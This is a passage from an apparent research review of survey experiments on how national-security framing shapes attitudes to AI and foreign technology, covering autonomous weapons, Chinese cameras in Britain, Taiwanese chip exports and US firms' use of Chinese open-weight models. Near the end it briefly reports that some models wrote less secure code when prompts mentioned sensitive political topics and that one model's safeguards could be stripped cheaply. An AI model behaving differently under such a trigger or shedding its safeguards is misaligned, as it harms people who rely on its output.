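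None of the texts explained a trade-off, so the experiment didn't test the conclusion, though it is plausible. Zhang and Dafoe note that people who read the war-risk text were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The correlation in that group was −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The trade-off is also debatable, since some people think China would negotiate more seriously with a stronger opponent. A fair test would have one group read about the trade-off and another read the opposing argument.

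### Weapons that rivals have or that protect soldiers

Experiments on autonomous weapons have found larger effects, perhaps because the descriptions give people a specific reason to change their answer. The widest gap is in the 2015 study of Americans, where support was 61% for protective, more effective weapons and 41% for offensive weapons that were no more effective.

Figures for the two mixed versions would show how much purpose and effectiveness each contributed. Suppose support was 50% for protective weapons that worked no better and 52% for offensive weapons that worked better. Protecting soldiers would then add 9 points (the average of 61 − 52 and 50 − 41), and working better would add 11 points (the average of 61 − 50 and 52 − 41).

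The main original study in this area, Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), describes two survey experiments on Americans. Horowitz found that people were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or non-state groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons to protect American forces.

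Horowitz was responding to some campaigners' argument that autonomous weapons are illegal because they offend the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war. The campaigners cite polls in which most people oppose the weapons, but those polls gave no context. If opposition shrinks once people imagine a rival with the same weapons, a bare majority against them is weak evidence of a settled moral objection. A majority in favor after a warning about rivals also doesn't show that people have stopped disliking the weapons.

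Surveys without random assignment show the same pattern. In 2018 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that support for using AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. Gallup got a similar result in 2025 when it asked people to suppose that other nations already had autonomous weapons. The answers show what people would want in a hypothetical situation, but not whether they consider it likely or had it in mind before the interviewer raised it.

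The result may differ from that of the arms-race experiment because people in 2018 already knew that China was investing in AI. A definite statement that an enemy has a weapon America lacks changes the situation people are judging.

### Newer tests of messages about AI

A short text can still change what Americans want the government to do about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a 2025 experiment on 2,142 people in which a positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The message wasn't about security, but the result suggests that brevity alone doesn't explain the weak results of 2018. People may have had fewer fixed opinions about AI and the environment than about China.

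A message about the AI race has also affected attitudes to privacy in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, published in 2025, reports an online experiment in which Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data after being reminded of the competition with the United States in AI or of US sanctions. Perhaps they thought their country needed data to win.

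Random assignment deals with some of the usual doubts about Chinese surveys. Respondents' caution with pollsters cancels out if it is the same in both groups, but not if the reminder itself increases the pressure to give a patriotic answer. A stronger test would offer people a real choice about sharing their data, preferably some days after the reminder.

Cheng (2026) argues in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* that the same nationalist sentiment can lead people to reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. If so, a security message could make people more hostile to foreign chatbots and more enthusiastic about domestic ones, while a survey question about "AI" in general might show no change.

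In the most detailed recent comparison of messages, security ranked somewhere in the middle. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

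Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. The weapons messages were most popular with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a security-oriented worldview, and suspect that current global tensions raised the scores for weapons messages in general.

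This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them important. But the scores are relative, so one of the 18 messages would have come first even if none of them would have moved anyone to sign a petition. No group answered the same policy questions without reading any messages, so the test can't show a change in opinion. People may also misjudge what persuades them. None of the six themes was the race with China or attacks by foreign governments, so the test provides little evidence about most of what people mean by national security.

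Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested a script in favor of AI safety and an opposing one that was optimistic about technology. Conservatives were more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would gain control of chips and use them against the United States. The optimistic script did badly, partly because respondents didn't believe its claims about miraculous health improvements.

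Both tests suggest that security messages appeal more to the American right. This is consistent with a Pew Research Center (2026) survey in which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said that being the leader in AI is important. But such messages may not change more minds on the right, since the opinions of Republicans who already worry about China may not shift much further. An experiment needs a large sample to compare the parties. In an experiment the size of Zhang and Dafoe's, each group would include perhaps 170 Republicans, and an effect on them would have to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant.

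### When trade becomes a security threat

Research on trade may help explain why people come to see an economic issue as a security issue. In an experiment reported in *When is international trade a security threat?*, Park and Kinne (2026) described invented trade relationships to Americans. They varied details including the military and economic gaps between the countries, whether the partner supported US foreign policy, and how trade affected individuals and the whole American economy.

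Both economic and security details made people more likely to consider trade a threat to national security, and harm to the whole economy had the strongest effect. A respondent could therefore see trade as a security threat because it would make the country poorer, even if spies or soldiers weren't mentioned. This is the broad sense of security that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described, and it seems to come naturally to people who have never heard of the debate.

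The same may be true of AI. If a message that AI will wreck the economy made people more likely to call it a national security threat, some of those who already call it one in polls may be thinking of layoffs. Researchers could test this by describing the same advance in Chinese AI to everyone, then telling some people that it would eliminate American jobs and others that it would help Chinese hackers. But trade may be a special case, because politicians have described it in the language of war for years.

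Park and Kinne also found that seeing trade as a security threat is different from supporting or opposing it. People can think trade with a country is risky and still want it, perhaps because the goods are cheap.

### How defensive moves look to the other side

A country that arms itself purely for defense can frighten a rival, which then arms too, and both end up less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma. It depends partly on people failing to see how their own country's actions look from outside.

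Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*. They found evidence of security dilemma logic among the public in both countries. They also tested a common remedy, asking people to consider the other side's point of view. It helped less than scholars had assumed and could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their country's identity or goals.

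This makes the findings on autonomous weapons look more worrying. Americans become more willing to develop such weapons when they imagine that other countries have them. If Chinese people react in the same way, an American program that most Americans see as a response to China would increase Chinese support for a Chinese program. That program would in turn increase American support for the next American one, even if neither public wanted a race.

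The finding on perspective-taking suggests that trying to calm people by explaining how American chip controls look from Beijing could backfire. Some readers might conclude that China's aims are even more hostile than they had thought. These experiments weren't about AI, however, and ordinary citizens don't decide what their armies buy. Citizens have a weaker kind of influence, since they can make it politically harder for leaders to show restraint.

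### The same threat, three different policies

American leaders have used security arguments both for building AI faster and for controlling it more strictly. Pew notes that President Trump has spoken of a race for global dominance, while President Biden emphasized keeping AI technology from adversaries such as China, which might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armies.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the argument made in Washington for developing AI quickly. Policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, so they see any rule that might slow American companies as a danger to the country. They then treat questions with several reasonable answers as questions of national survival. Equating leadership with security is the weak point in this argument, because an unregulated model that foreign hackers can steal or misuse could leave the country less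 safe even if it is the best in the world.

Politicians have likewise used security concerns both to justify protectionism and to oppose it, according to Beesley and Oak's (2020) *Trading with the Enemy?*, a study of Ukrainian opinion on trade with Russia. People can see trade with an enemy as a source of dependence or as a reason for the enemy to keep the peace.

Fear of a rival can even lead people to favor a treaty. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious tests worried that if the United States regulated its own AI, nothing would make China do the same, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That fits the stronger preference for international rules on warfare in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

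Support for an agreement probably depends on whether people think the other side would join and comply. In 2018, Americans saw, on average, a 48% chance that the United States and China could cooperate to make AI safe and consistent with human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate to prevent surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. A message that raised these estimates might increase support for a treaty even if it did not reduce fear of China.

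Researchers could measure separately how the threat and the proposed response affect opinion. A random half of the sample would read about a foreign government using AI to shut down American hospitals, and the other half would read nothing. Within each half, a third would rate a plan to develop AI faster, a third a ban on chip sales, and a third a treaty with inspections. If the threat raised support for all three plans by about the same amount, it would make people want some response but leave politicians free to choose which one. If it raised support only for the chip ban, presenting AI as a security issue would lead people to favor that particular policy.

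## Experiments on buying foreign technology and paying for security

People in Britain and Taiwan say they would accept higher costs to avoid relying on Chinese technology or to protect a lead over it. The best evidence comes from two experiments by Singer, which asked about specific costs, as few polls do, though respondents didn't have to pay them. In Britain, far fewer people would switch from British surveillance cameras to half-price foreign ones if the foreign cameras were Chinese than if they were American. In Taiwan, about half of respondents would accept a 10% rise in living costs to restrict chip exports, and more would do so after reading that China might catch up. It's less clear that fear for national security explains the answers, particularly in Britain.

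### A choice between cameras

Surveillance cameras are a good test because they are sensitive but easy to buy. Firms in China, the United States, Sweden, Japan and several other countries sell them, so buyers can compare prices, whereas a fighter jet usually has one maker and a government must pay its price or go without. But a camera in a public square could let a foreign government watch the people there. Singer expected the public to favor friendshoring, which means buying important goods from allied countries rather than rivals. If so, a low price should be much more attractive when the seller is an ally than when it is a rival that would gain money and perhaps data.

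YouGov surveyed 1,793 adults in Great Britain for the experiment in August 2022, when few people were talking about Chinese cameras. The issue reached the front pages six months later, when the government's surveillance camera commissioner reported that over half of police force areas in England and Wales used foreign equipment that had raised security or ethical concerns.

The experiment had three steps:

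1. Everyone imagined the British government buying cameras from a British firm to watch public spaces, at either £100 or £200 each. The cameras had passed an official quality check. Respondents said whether the government should buy them.
2. They then read about cameras of the same quality from another firm. Chance decided whether that firm was American or Chinese, and whether it charged the same price as the British firm or half as much.
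3. They chose the British cameras, the foreign cameras, either one equally, no cameras at all, or "don't know".

British cameras were the most popular answer in all four groups. The second most popular was no cameras at all, which over 26% of each group chose. The main analysis compares only people who chose one of the cameras, leaving out those who wanted none, were indifferent or were unsure.

Of those, nearly 91% preferred British cameras to Chinese ones and 83% preferred them to American ones, averaged over both prices. The shares in the table are rough estimates based on these averages and the effect of the discount. The numbers of people are for the full groups, before exclusions.

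| Rival cameras | Same price | Half price |
|---|---|---|
| American | About 91% chose British (457 people) | About 73% chose British (426 people) |
| Chinese | About 94% chose British (447 people) | About 88% chose British (463 people) |

To estimate the effects, Singer used a regression that can be written as:

chose British = b₀ + b₁ × Chinese + b₂ × discount + b₃ × (Chinese × discount) + controls + error.

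"Chinese" equals 1 if the rival firm was Chinese and 0 if it was American, and "discount" equals 1 if the foreign cameras were half price. The discount changes support for British cameras by b₂ when the rival is American, because the terms with "Chinese" are then zero, and by b₂ + b₃ when the rival is Chinese. So b₃, the interaction coefficient, measures how much less a Chinese discount draws people away from British cameras than an American one does. The controls include age, income, education and past votes.

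In separate regressions with controls, the discount had an effect of 21.4 percentage points for American cameras and 6.9 points for Chinese ones, a difference of 14.5 points. Without controls, the effects were 18.3 and 6.7 points, a difference of 11.6. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so the comparison without controls is also valid, and a range of 11 to 15 points is a safer estimate of the difference than 14.5 alone.

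With controls, the effect of the Chinese discount was significant only at the 90% level. This is consistent with the theory, under which the effect should be small. The relevant test is whether the two discounts had different effects, and the interaction term was significant at the 95% level.

### How sensitive people were to price

Singer calls this pattern "alliance-based price elasticity". In economics, price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Using the approximate shares above, the half-price offer raised the share choosing American cameras from 9% to 27%, and the share choosing Chinese cameras from 6% to 12%. Measuring each change against the midpoint of its two values gives:

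American: (18 ÷ 18) ÷ (−50 ÷ 75) = −1.5

Chinese: (6 ÷ 9) ÷ (−50 ÷ 75) = −1.0

Demand for American cameras was therefore more sensitive to price, as the theory predicts. But halving the price of Chinese cameras still roughly doubled the number of people who wanted them, so the theory overstates how insensitive the public is to price when trade would help a rival.

The difference between the countries also looks smaller in proportional terms, because demand tripled in one and doubled in the other. As a check, Singer reran the analysis with logistic regression, which compares odds rather than percentage points, but only for each country separately, saying that this method can't include an interaction term. It can, though the result is harder to interpret. A rough calculation from the shares in the table gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the countries on that scale, so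 the difference could be due to chance. Percentage points are arguably more relevant to a government that wants to know how many voters a discount would win over, but the result needs repeating because it depends on the choice of scale.

### Whether security explains the difference

At equal prices, nearly everyone who expressed a preference chose British cameras, whichever country the rival came from. This looks like a preference for British goods in general. The thesis concludes that people chose British cameras to protect jobs and did not show an understanding of the technical risks.

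Protecting jobs can explain why British cameras were so popular, but it doesn't easily explain why discounts on American and Chinese cameras had such different effects. A British factory loses the same order whether the contract goes to the US or China, so someone who cared only about British jobs would resist both discounts equally. People must have had some other reason for resisting Chinese cameras more, which might be fear of spying, dislike of the Chinese government, concern about working conditions, or just warmer feelings toward Americans.

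Doubts about whether a half-price Chinese camera is as good as a British one don't seem to have been a major factor. When respondents explained their choices in their own words, only 12 (0.7%) mentioned a difference in quality, while 68 said the quality was the same. A few more may have had doubts about quality that they didn't mention. Another 31 respondents mentioned the environment, such as emissions from shipping.

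The answers about real-life examples support the security explanation less. About a fifth of respondents (354 people) said the scenario reminded them of something in the news. By far the most common example was the Chinese company Huawei and its 5G networks, which the British government had debated largely as a security issue. Of those who read about Chinese cameras, 117 mentioned Huawei, as did 67 of those who read only about British and American ones. But people who mentioned Huawei weren't noticeably more likely to choose British cameras. Only five people mentioned surveillance cameras or the Chinese firms that make them, so most respondents evidently didn't have a particular security scandal in mind.

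The design's biggest gap is that it lacks an ordinary product for comparison. Suppose another group had chosen between British and foreign park benches, and a discount had been 10 points more effective for American benches than for Chinese ones. Then only 4.5 of the 14.5 points for cameras could reflect anything specific to surveillance technology, and the rest would reflect a general reluctance to buy from China. If there had been no difference for benches, the security explanation would be much stronger.

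The survey did include questions that could help show whether security was the reason. After making their choice, people said whether buying the foreign cameras would be good or bad for national security, and picked up to three worries from a list that included hacking, personal data reaching the foreign government, working conditions and British dependence on the other country. Singer's chapter on the experiment doesn't report these answers. If the American and Chinese discounts had the same effect on people who saw no threat to national security, but very different effects on people who saw one, that would be fairly good evidence that security was the reason. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people might name a security worry afterwards to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

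In a plan written before the survey, Singer predicted something close to this, that price would matter most to people who saw little risk. Singer also predicted that price and the seller's country would each have an effect, but not that the two would interact. The plan listed comparing results by country only as something to explore, with no specific prediction. The main finding is therefore more tentative than if Singer had predicted it.

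The analysis left out people who wanted no cameras, so at most 74% of each group remained, or about 1,330 people in all. The number was probably lower, because people who were indifferent or unsure were dropped too. As a share of everyone surveyed, the American discount therefore had an effect of at most about 16 points, and the Chinese discount at most about 5. Many of those who rejected all cameras were worried about privacy or misuse, so an analysis of how people weigh the dangers of surveillance excluded some of those most concerned about it.

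The experiment is good evidence that Britons resist a bargain more when it comes from China than when it comes from the United States, but it is at best suggestive evidence that they do so for the sake of national security. The timing may also have affected the result, since both candidates for prime minister were taking a hard line on China that month, although British policy toward China became more hawkish afterwards. And the savings would have gone to the government, so respondents who turned down a £100 discount on a camera weren't giving up £100 of their own money.

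### What Taiwanese people would pay to protect their chip industry

The Taiwanese experiment concerned a cost that people would feel directly. Taiwan produces about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, almost all of them at one company, TSMC. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on these chips helps protect the island from attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Restricting exports could help preserve Taiwan's lead, but it would also reduce sales and possibly raise prices at home.

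Singer surveyed 2,501 people in Taiwan between May 31 and June 20, 2024. Everyone read about Taiwan's share of advanced chip production and the belief that it protects the island. A control group read nothing more. The others also read that either the United States or China was investing billions of dollars in its own chip industry and, according to international experts, could overtake Taiwan as soon as 2029 or 2034. Everyone then said whether they would support limits on chip exports that raised living costs by 10%.

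For a household that spends $40,000 a year, that would mean spending another $4,000 a year to live the same way. Even so, about half of the control group said yes, as did 59% of people who had read about Chinese competition. In the regressions, the estimated effect of that text was about 7 points. Reading about American competition had no clear effect.

The contrast between the two competitors helps distinguish the security frame from the race frame. In both versions of the text, Taiwan might lose its lead. If people mainly wanted their country to stay first, for pride or profit, American competition should have bothered them too. Singer considered that it might even bother them more, since a United States that makes its own advanced chips would have less reason to defend Taiwan, but the results did not support this. People reacted to the prospect of China in particular getting ahead, which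 fits concern about security better than concern about leadership.

The policy itself could also have produced the contrast. It makes sense to refuse to sell chips to a hostile competitor, but it would be strange to refuse to sell them to a country that might defend Taiwan. Someone could be just as worried about American competition and still see no point in export restrictions. A question about higher taxes to fund chip research, for example, would avoid this problem because that measure would help Taiwan keep its lead over any competitor.

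A third of those who read about a competitor couldn't correctly recall which country it was. If the text affected only those who took it in, a 7-point average effect would mean an effect of about 10 points among them (7 ÷ 0.67). But some people may have noticed the country when they read the text and forgotten it by the end of the long survey.

Support also fell as the restrictions got broader. Respondents generally supported limiting sales of the most advanced chips to competitors, were split on limiting sales of all chips to competitors, and generally opposed limiting sales to the whole world, which would cost Taiwan the most. This suggests that they were considering the economic damage and not just approving of whatever sounded patriotic.

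Even the control group had just read that chips help protect Taiwan, which may have raised support for paying more. The survey doesn't show how many people would accept higher prices without that reminder. Taiwan is also an extreme case, as Singer points out, because one industry matters so much and the threat of invasion is so serious. If only about half of people there would accept a 10% rise in living costs, the share is probably lower in countries where people feel safer.

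### Differences by party and age

Party made a much bigger difference than the text about China. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) emphasizes Taiwan's separateness from China, while the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) has closer historical and cultural ties to it. Among people in their forties who read nothing about competition, an estimated 68.9% of DPP voters would accept the 10% increase, compared with 41% of KMT voters. Voters for the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) were also less willing than DPP voters to accept it.

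In one set of estimates in the thesis, reading about Chinese competition raised support by 7.1 points among DPP voters, 8.8 among KMT voters and 9 among TPP voters. The slightly larger increases for the two opposition parties come from the model, which assumes the same response in every party and multiplies everyone's odds of saying yes by about 1.4. This produces a larger change in percentage points for groups that start closer to 50%, so the estimates don't show how each party's voters actually reacted.

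When Singer analyzed each party separately, the effect of Chinese competition was statistically significant only among DPP voters, and Singer concluded that these voters are more sensitive to it. That may be right, but a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another don't prove that the groups differ. For example, hypothetical effects of 9 points in one party and 6 in another could easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, even if the 3-point difference between them was well within the range of chance. Testing the difference directly would require an interaction term, as in the camera experiment.

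Older people were more willing to pay. Of respondents aged 70 and over, 66% would accept the 10% increase, compared with 47% of those in their twenties. The gap narrows to about 11 points among people who voted the same way, so part of the difference seems to come from how the generations vote. The age gap is also less robust than the party gap. When the analysis used four levels of support instead of yes or no, only people in their sixties differed clearly from those in their twenties.

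One survey can't show whether this is an effect of age or of generation. If people become more willing to sacrifice for the country as they grow older, today's young adults will eventually think like their grandparents. But if growing up in a democratic Taiwan has made them permanently less willing to pay, support for costly measures will shrink as older voters die. Singer suggests that partisan and generational divisions could threaten Taiwan's lead in chips. The party gap is the more immediate concern, because a KMT victory in the 2028 presidential election would bring in a government whose voters mostly opposed paying this price in 2024.

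### Paying more to buy from friends

Americans also tend to support friendshoring when told only that it might cost more. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Favor 'Friendshoring' Approach for Supply Chains*, majorities at every income level preferred it, though support was lowest in households with incomes below $25,000 a year.

That seems to conflict with the council's more recent finding that only 34% of Americans would significantly reduce trade with China if it raised costs for consumers. The date could explain part of the difference, because support for reducing trade has dropped since 2021. The questions are also framed differently. Friendshoring sounds constructive and mentions friends, while the other question is about giving something up. Neither specifies how much prices would rise. In research by Clark, Kreps and Rao that Singer cites, both Democrats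 and Republicans supported bringing semiconductor production back to the United States unless the price increases were severe. Specific figures like the 10% in the Taiwanese survey are therefore important, because people who accept "higher costs" may be imagining anything from a few cents to a few thousand dollars.

The country's opinion leaders seem to underestimate this willingness to pay. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked them whether the public preferred cheap products or products from friendly countries, they tended to say cheap products. Democratic opinion leaders, for example, guessed that 59% of the public would choose them. If politicians make the same mistake, they may avoid measures that most voters would tolerate, though people who say in a survey that they would pay more may not do so when they shop.

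### Advanced technology from a competitor

The experiments on cameras and chips don't show how people weigh security against the benefits of better technology. In a pilot study described in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu told 199 Americans about a technology that was becoming popular with consumers, either an AI product or electric vehicles. They randomly described it as highly advanced with great economic potential or only average, and its owner as American or foreign. Foreign owners came from a friendly or competing country, which was either a democracy or not. Respondents then said how far the government should restrict or encourage the technology's use. In the table, higher numbers mean more encouragement.

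| Technology | American | Friendly country | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Advanced | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Support was lowest for advanced technology from a competitor. More advanced technology did not get more support in any column, and it got less if it was foreign. This would make sense if respondents were thinking about power, because the best foreign AI product would also make the United States most dependent on its owner.

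The sample is far too small to establish that. If the various kinds of owner were equally common, each of the four foreign averages comes from about 40 people. Answers had a standard deviation of 1.10, so a difference between two such averages must exceed

1.96 × 1.10 × √(1 ÷ 40 + 1 ÷ 40) = 0.48

to be statistically significant. The gaps of 0.3 between friends and competitors, and between average and advanced foreign technology, are both smaller than that. The clearest result is that people preferred American technology to foreign technology.

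The pilot's regression results also don't match the table. They show a negative effect for friendly countries, which would mean people preferred technology from competitors. A label was probably reversed, since the table and most of the other results show the opposite. The regression also shows that how advanced the technology was had almost no effect (0.02), although the table shows a clear drop for foreign products. Until Zhang and Zu's larger study resolves this, it's best to treat the pilot as a source of hypotheses.

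Zhang and Zu planned to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China. Samples of that size would reduce the smallest detectable difference between two of the foreign averages from 0.48 to about 0.15. They also planned to ask whether people expected the technology to affect jobs, efficiency and inequality, or to create security risks and dependence, which would help show why people wanted to restrict it. The AI version gives ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples, so a respondent who reads about a competing country without free elections will almost certainly think of China. The answer may then reflect feelings about China more than any of the listed features.

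### How security changes the weight of economic benefits

Security can affect a choice in two ways. It can make an option less attractive by a fixed amount, as a higher price would, or it can make people less attentive to other features, so that even a large discount hardly matters. The camera experiment seems to have found the second effect, and older research on trade also offers evidence for it.

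DiGiuseppe and Kleinberg (2018), in *Economics, security, and individual-level preferences for trade agreements*, ran a conjoint experiment on 2,512 Americans in July 2016. Respondents judged possible trade agreements that differed in their economic effects, such as growth and employment, and in their implications for security. For example, the partner might be a military ally, a rival, or something in between, such as a country on bad terms with one of America's enemies. The agreement might also increase or reduce American influence in the world.

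Information about security affected support for the agreements and reduced the weight people gave to some, but not all, economic benefits. For example, suppose people who read only about economics are 12 points more likely to support an agreement that creates jobs than one that destroys them, but the difference is only 7 points among people who also read about security. The security information has then reduced the weight people give to jobs.

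DiGiuseppe and Kleinberg also found signs that security arguments are better at turning people against an agreement than at winning their support. If this holds for technology, telling people that a chatbot comes from a rival would lower their support for it more than telling them it comes from an ally would raise it. Singer's experiment can't test this because it had no neutral country. The respondents also ranked five countries by where they would like Britain to buy cameras if price and quality were the same. Britain came first, followed by Germany and the United States at about the same level, then China, then Russia. The order fits friendshoring, but it doesn't show whether people like allies, dislike rivals or both.

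People may also separate the economy from security less neatly than researchers do. In a 2016 Chicago Council survey that DiGiuseppe and Kleinberg cite, 71% of Americans said economic strength mattered more than military strength for a country's power and influence, and 28% said the opposite. Someone with the majority view could see buying British cameras to save jobs as a way to keep Britain strong too. That is a security reason in the broad sense, but the camera experiment could not distinguish it from ordinary protectionism.

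In the German study of data centers, respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to both American and Chinese ones, even though the United States is an ally. Either Germans worry about depending on anyone outside Europe, or they trust American companies less with data than Britons trust them with cameras. Attitudes toward AI systems could follow the German pattern, since people tell chatbots things that street cameras would not record.

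### Testing the choice of an AI assistant

None of these experiments had people choose an AI assistant for their own use. A conjoint experiment could do this by showing pairs of assistants that vary at random in monthly price, quality of answers, where the company is based and where it stores conversations. Suppose each extra $10 a month makes people 8 points less likely to choose an assistant, and a Chinese developer makes them 16 points less likely. Then avoiding a Chinese developer is worth

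16 ÷ 8 × $10 = $20 a month.

The same calculation would put a dollar value on better answers or stronger privacy, so the experiment could show how much higher quality would have to be to outweigh a Chinese origin. The dollar amounts would be less reliable than the comparisons between them, because people spend hypothetical money more freely than real money.

The TikTok and camera results are hard to interpret because they don't separate worries about data from other objections to Chinese technology. Varying the developer's country separately from the place of storage would help. Carol, the van driver from Ohio, might reject a Chinese assistant because she doesn't want a foreign government to read her messages about her son. Then she should mind much less if the same model ran on a computer in Ohio, which is possible with open-weight models. If the penalty for a Chinese developer fell from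 16 points to 4 when conversations stayed in the United States, most of the objection would be about data. If it stayed at 16, the objection would be to China itself, to the money going there, or to what the model might say.

Researchers could fill the gap left by the camera experiment by adding an ordinary product, such as a desk lamp. To make the spending less hypothetical, they could give each participant $100 and carry out one of that person's choices. The participant would receive a subscription to the assistant they picked and the rest of the money in cash.

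## What people and companies use despite security warnings

Many people and companies use Chinese technology that American officials have called a danger to the country. DeepSeek's chatbot topped the US app stores in January 2025, and about a third of American adults used TikTok during the dispute over banning it. Companies such as Airbnb run Chinese AI models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. People's stated worries may still be sincere, since the users may not be the people who worry, and some ways of using a Chinese model send no data to China.

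### DeepSeek and TikTok

Soon after DeepSeek released its new model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores. *MMM* (Lee, 2025), a post for the app research firm Sensor Tower, estimates that the chatbot's global downloads exceeded ChatGPT's in the first 19 days after launch. RAND contrasts this demand for Chinese products with the concern about Chinese leadership in AI that its survey found that spring.

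People's use of DeepSeek conflicts with their stated views less than it appears to. Someone can want American AI companies to win and still use a Chinese app. App store charts also reflect recent downloads, so a few days of curiosity about an app in the news can put it at the top. And some of the strongest warnings came later. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek's website and app act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

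People were still using DeepSeek after the security warnings. PYMNTS's *Remember DeepSeek?* cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that DeepSeek's website had 436 million visits in May 2025, third among AI chatbots behind ChatGPT (5.5 billion) and Gemini (528 million). PYMNTS doesn't name a country, so the figures are probably worldwide and include many people whose governments never warned them.

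The best figures on later use of DeepSeek are for mainland China. According to Tech Edition (2025), the research firm QuestMobile reported in July 2025 that DeepSeek's average monthly downloads had fallen by 72% in a quarter, to 22.6 million, while monthly users had fallen by only 9%, to 170 million. Downloads can therefore fall sharply while most users stay, so DeepSeek's position in the US charts is a poor measure of how many Americans kept using it.

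TikTok is a better test of whether people leave a product after a warning, because its users had years to hear the arguments. RAND cites a Pew figure that a third of American adults used the app, published in December 2024, eight months after Congress passed the law threatening a ban. One figure can't show whether use was rising or falling, but TikTok clearly remained popular. Leaving it is also harder than not trying a new chatbot, since people lose their followers and the videos they enjoy.

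### Chinese models inside American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two congressional committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) had spent seven months examining Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that the models are already widely used across the economy, though much of that use is hard to track.

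The Bot Mutiny blog post *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the report. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its main coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

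Two figures suggest how common this is, though neither measures market share. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about comparing prices than most companies do, which would make the figure too high for companies in general, but it also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, but many downloads are only trials, and some come from outside the United States.

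All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to Uren. When companies pay to use models over the internet, American ones can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas a company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had publicly explained that Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to an April 2026 letter to him from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China. The companies also had few American open-weight models to choose from. The best one came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

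The committees mainly object that the country will become dependent on Chinese technology. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. A model could be harder to remove, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. But DoorDash's experience suggests that dependence is still limited. The company said replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

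The committees also worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. According to Bot Mutiny, the report cites researchers who found that some of the models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect.

DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. This account doesn't fit cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery's view, quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), that companies "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash seems to have chosen models for price and quality, then tried to manage the security risks.

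The report says that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, can build complete cyberattack tools, and that someone could remove most of its safeguards for about $4,400. Hackers could download the model even if no American company used it.

Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The warnings may have worked, but SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, has a commercial reason to prefer the Grok models it is developing. A company might also be more worried about new regulations than about Chinese spying.

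Executives and engineers made these decisions, so they are almost no evidence of public opinion. Carol, the van driver from Ohio, could ask Airbnb's assistant about a refund without knowing that it used a Chinese model. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration is considering making companies disclose their use of such models. If it does, researchers could check whether customers leave when they find out.

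### An app and a downloaded model

Messages typed into DeepSeek's app or website go to servers in China, where the authorities may be able to obtain them. An open-weight model runs on whichever computer holds a copy of it, so messages don't have to go to the developer.

| Way of using a Chinese model | Where the messages go | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or website | Servers in China | Chinese authorities may obtain the data; answers may be slanted or faulty |
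| A copy hosted by an American company | That company's servers | The host may leak the data; answers may be slanted or faulty |
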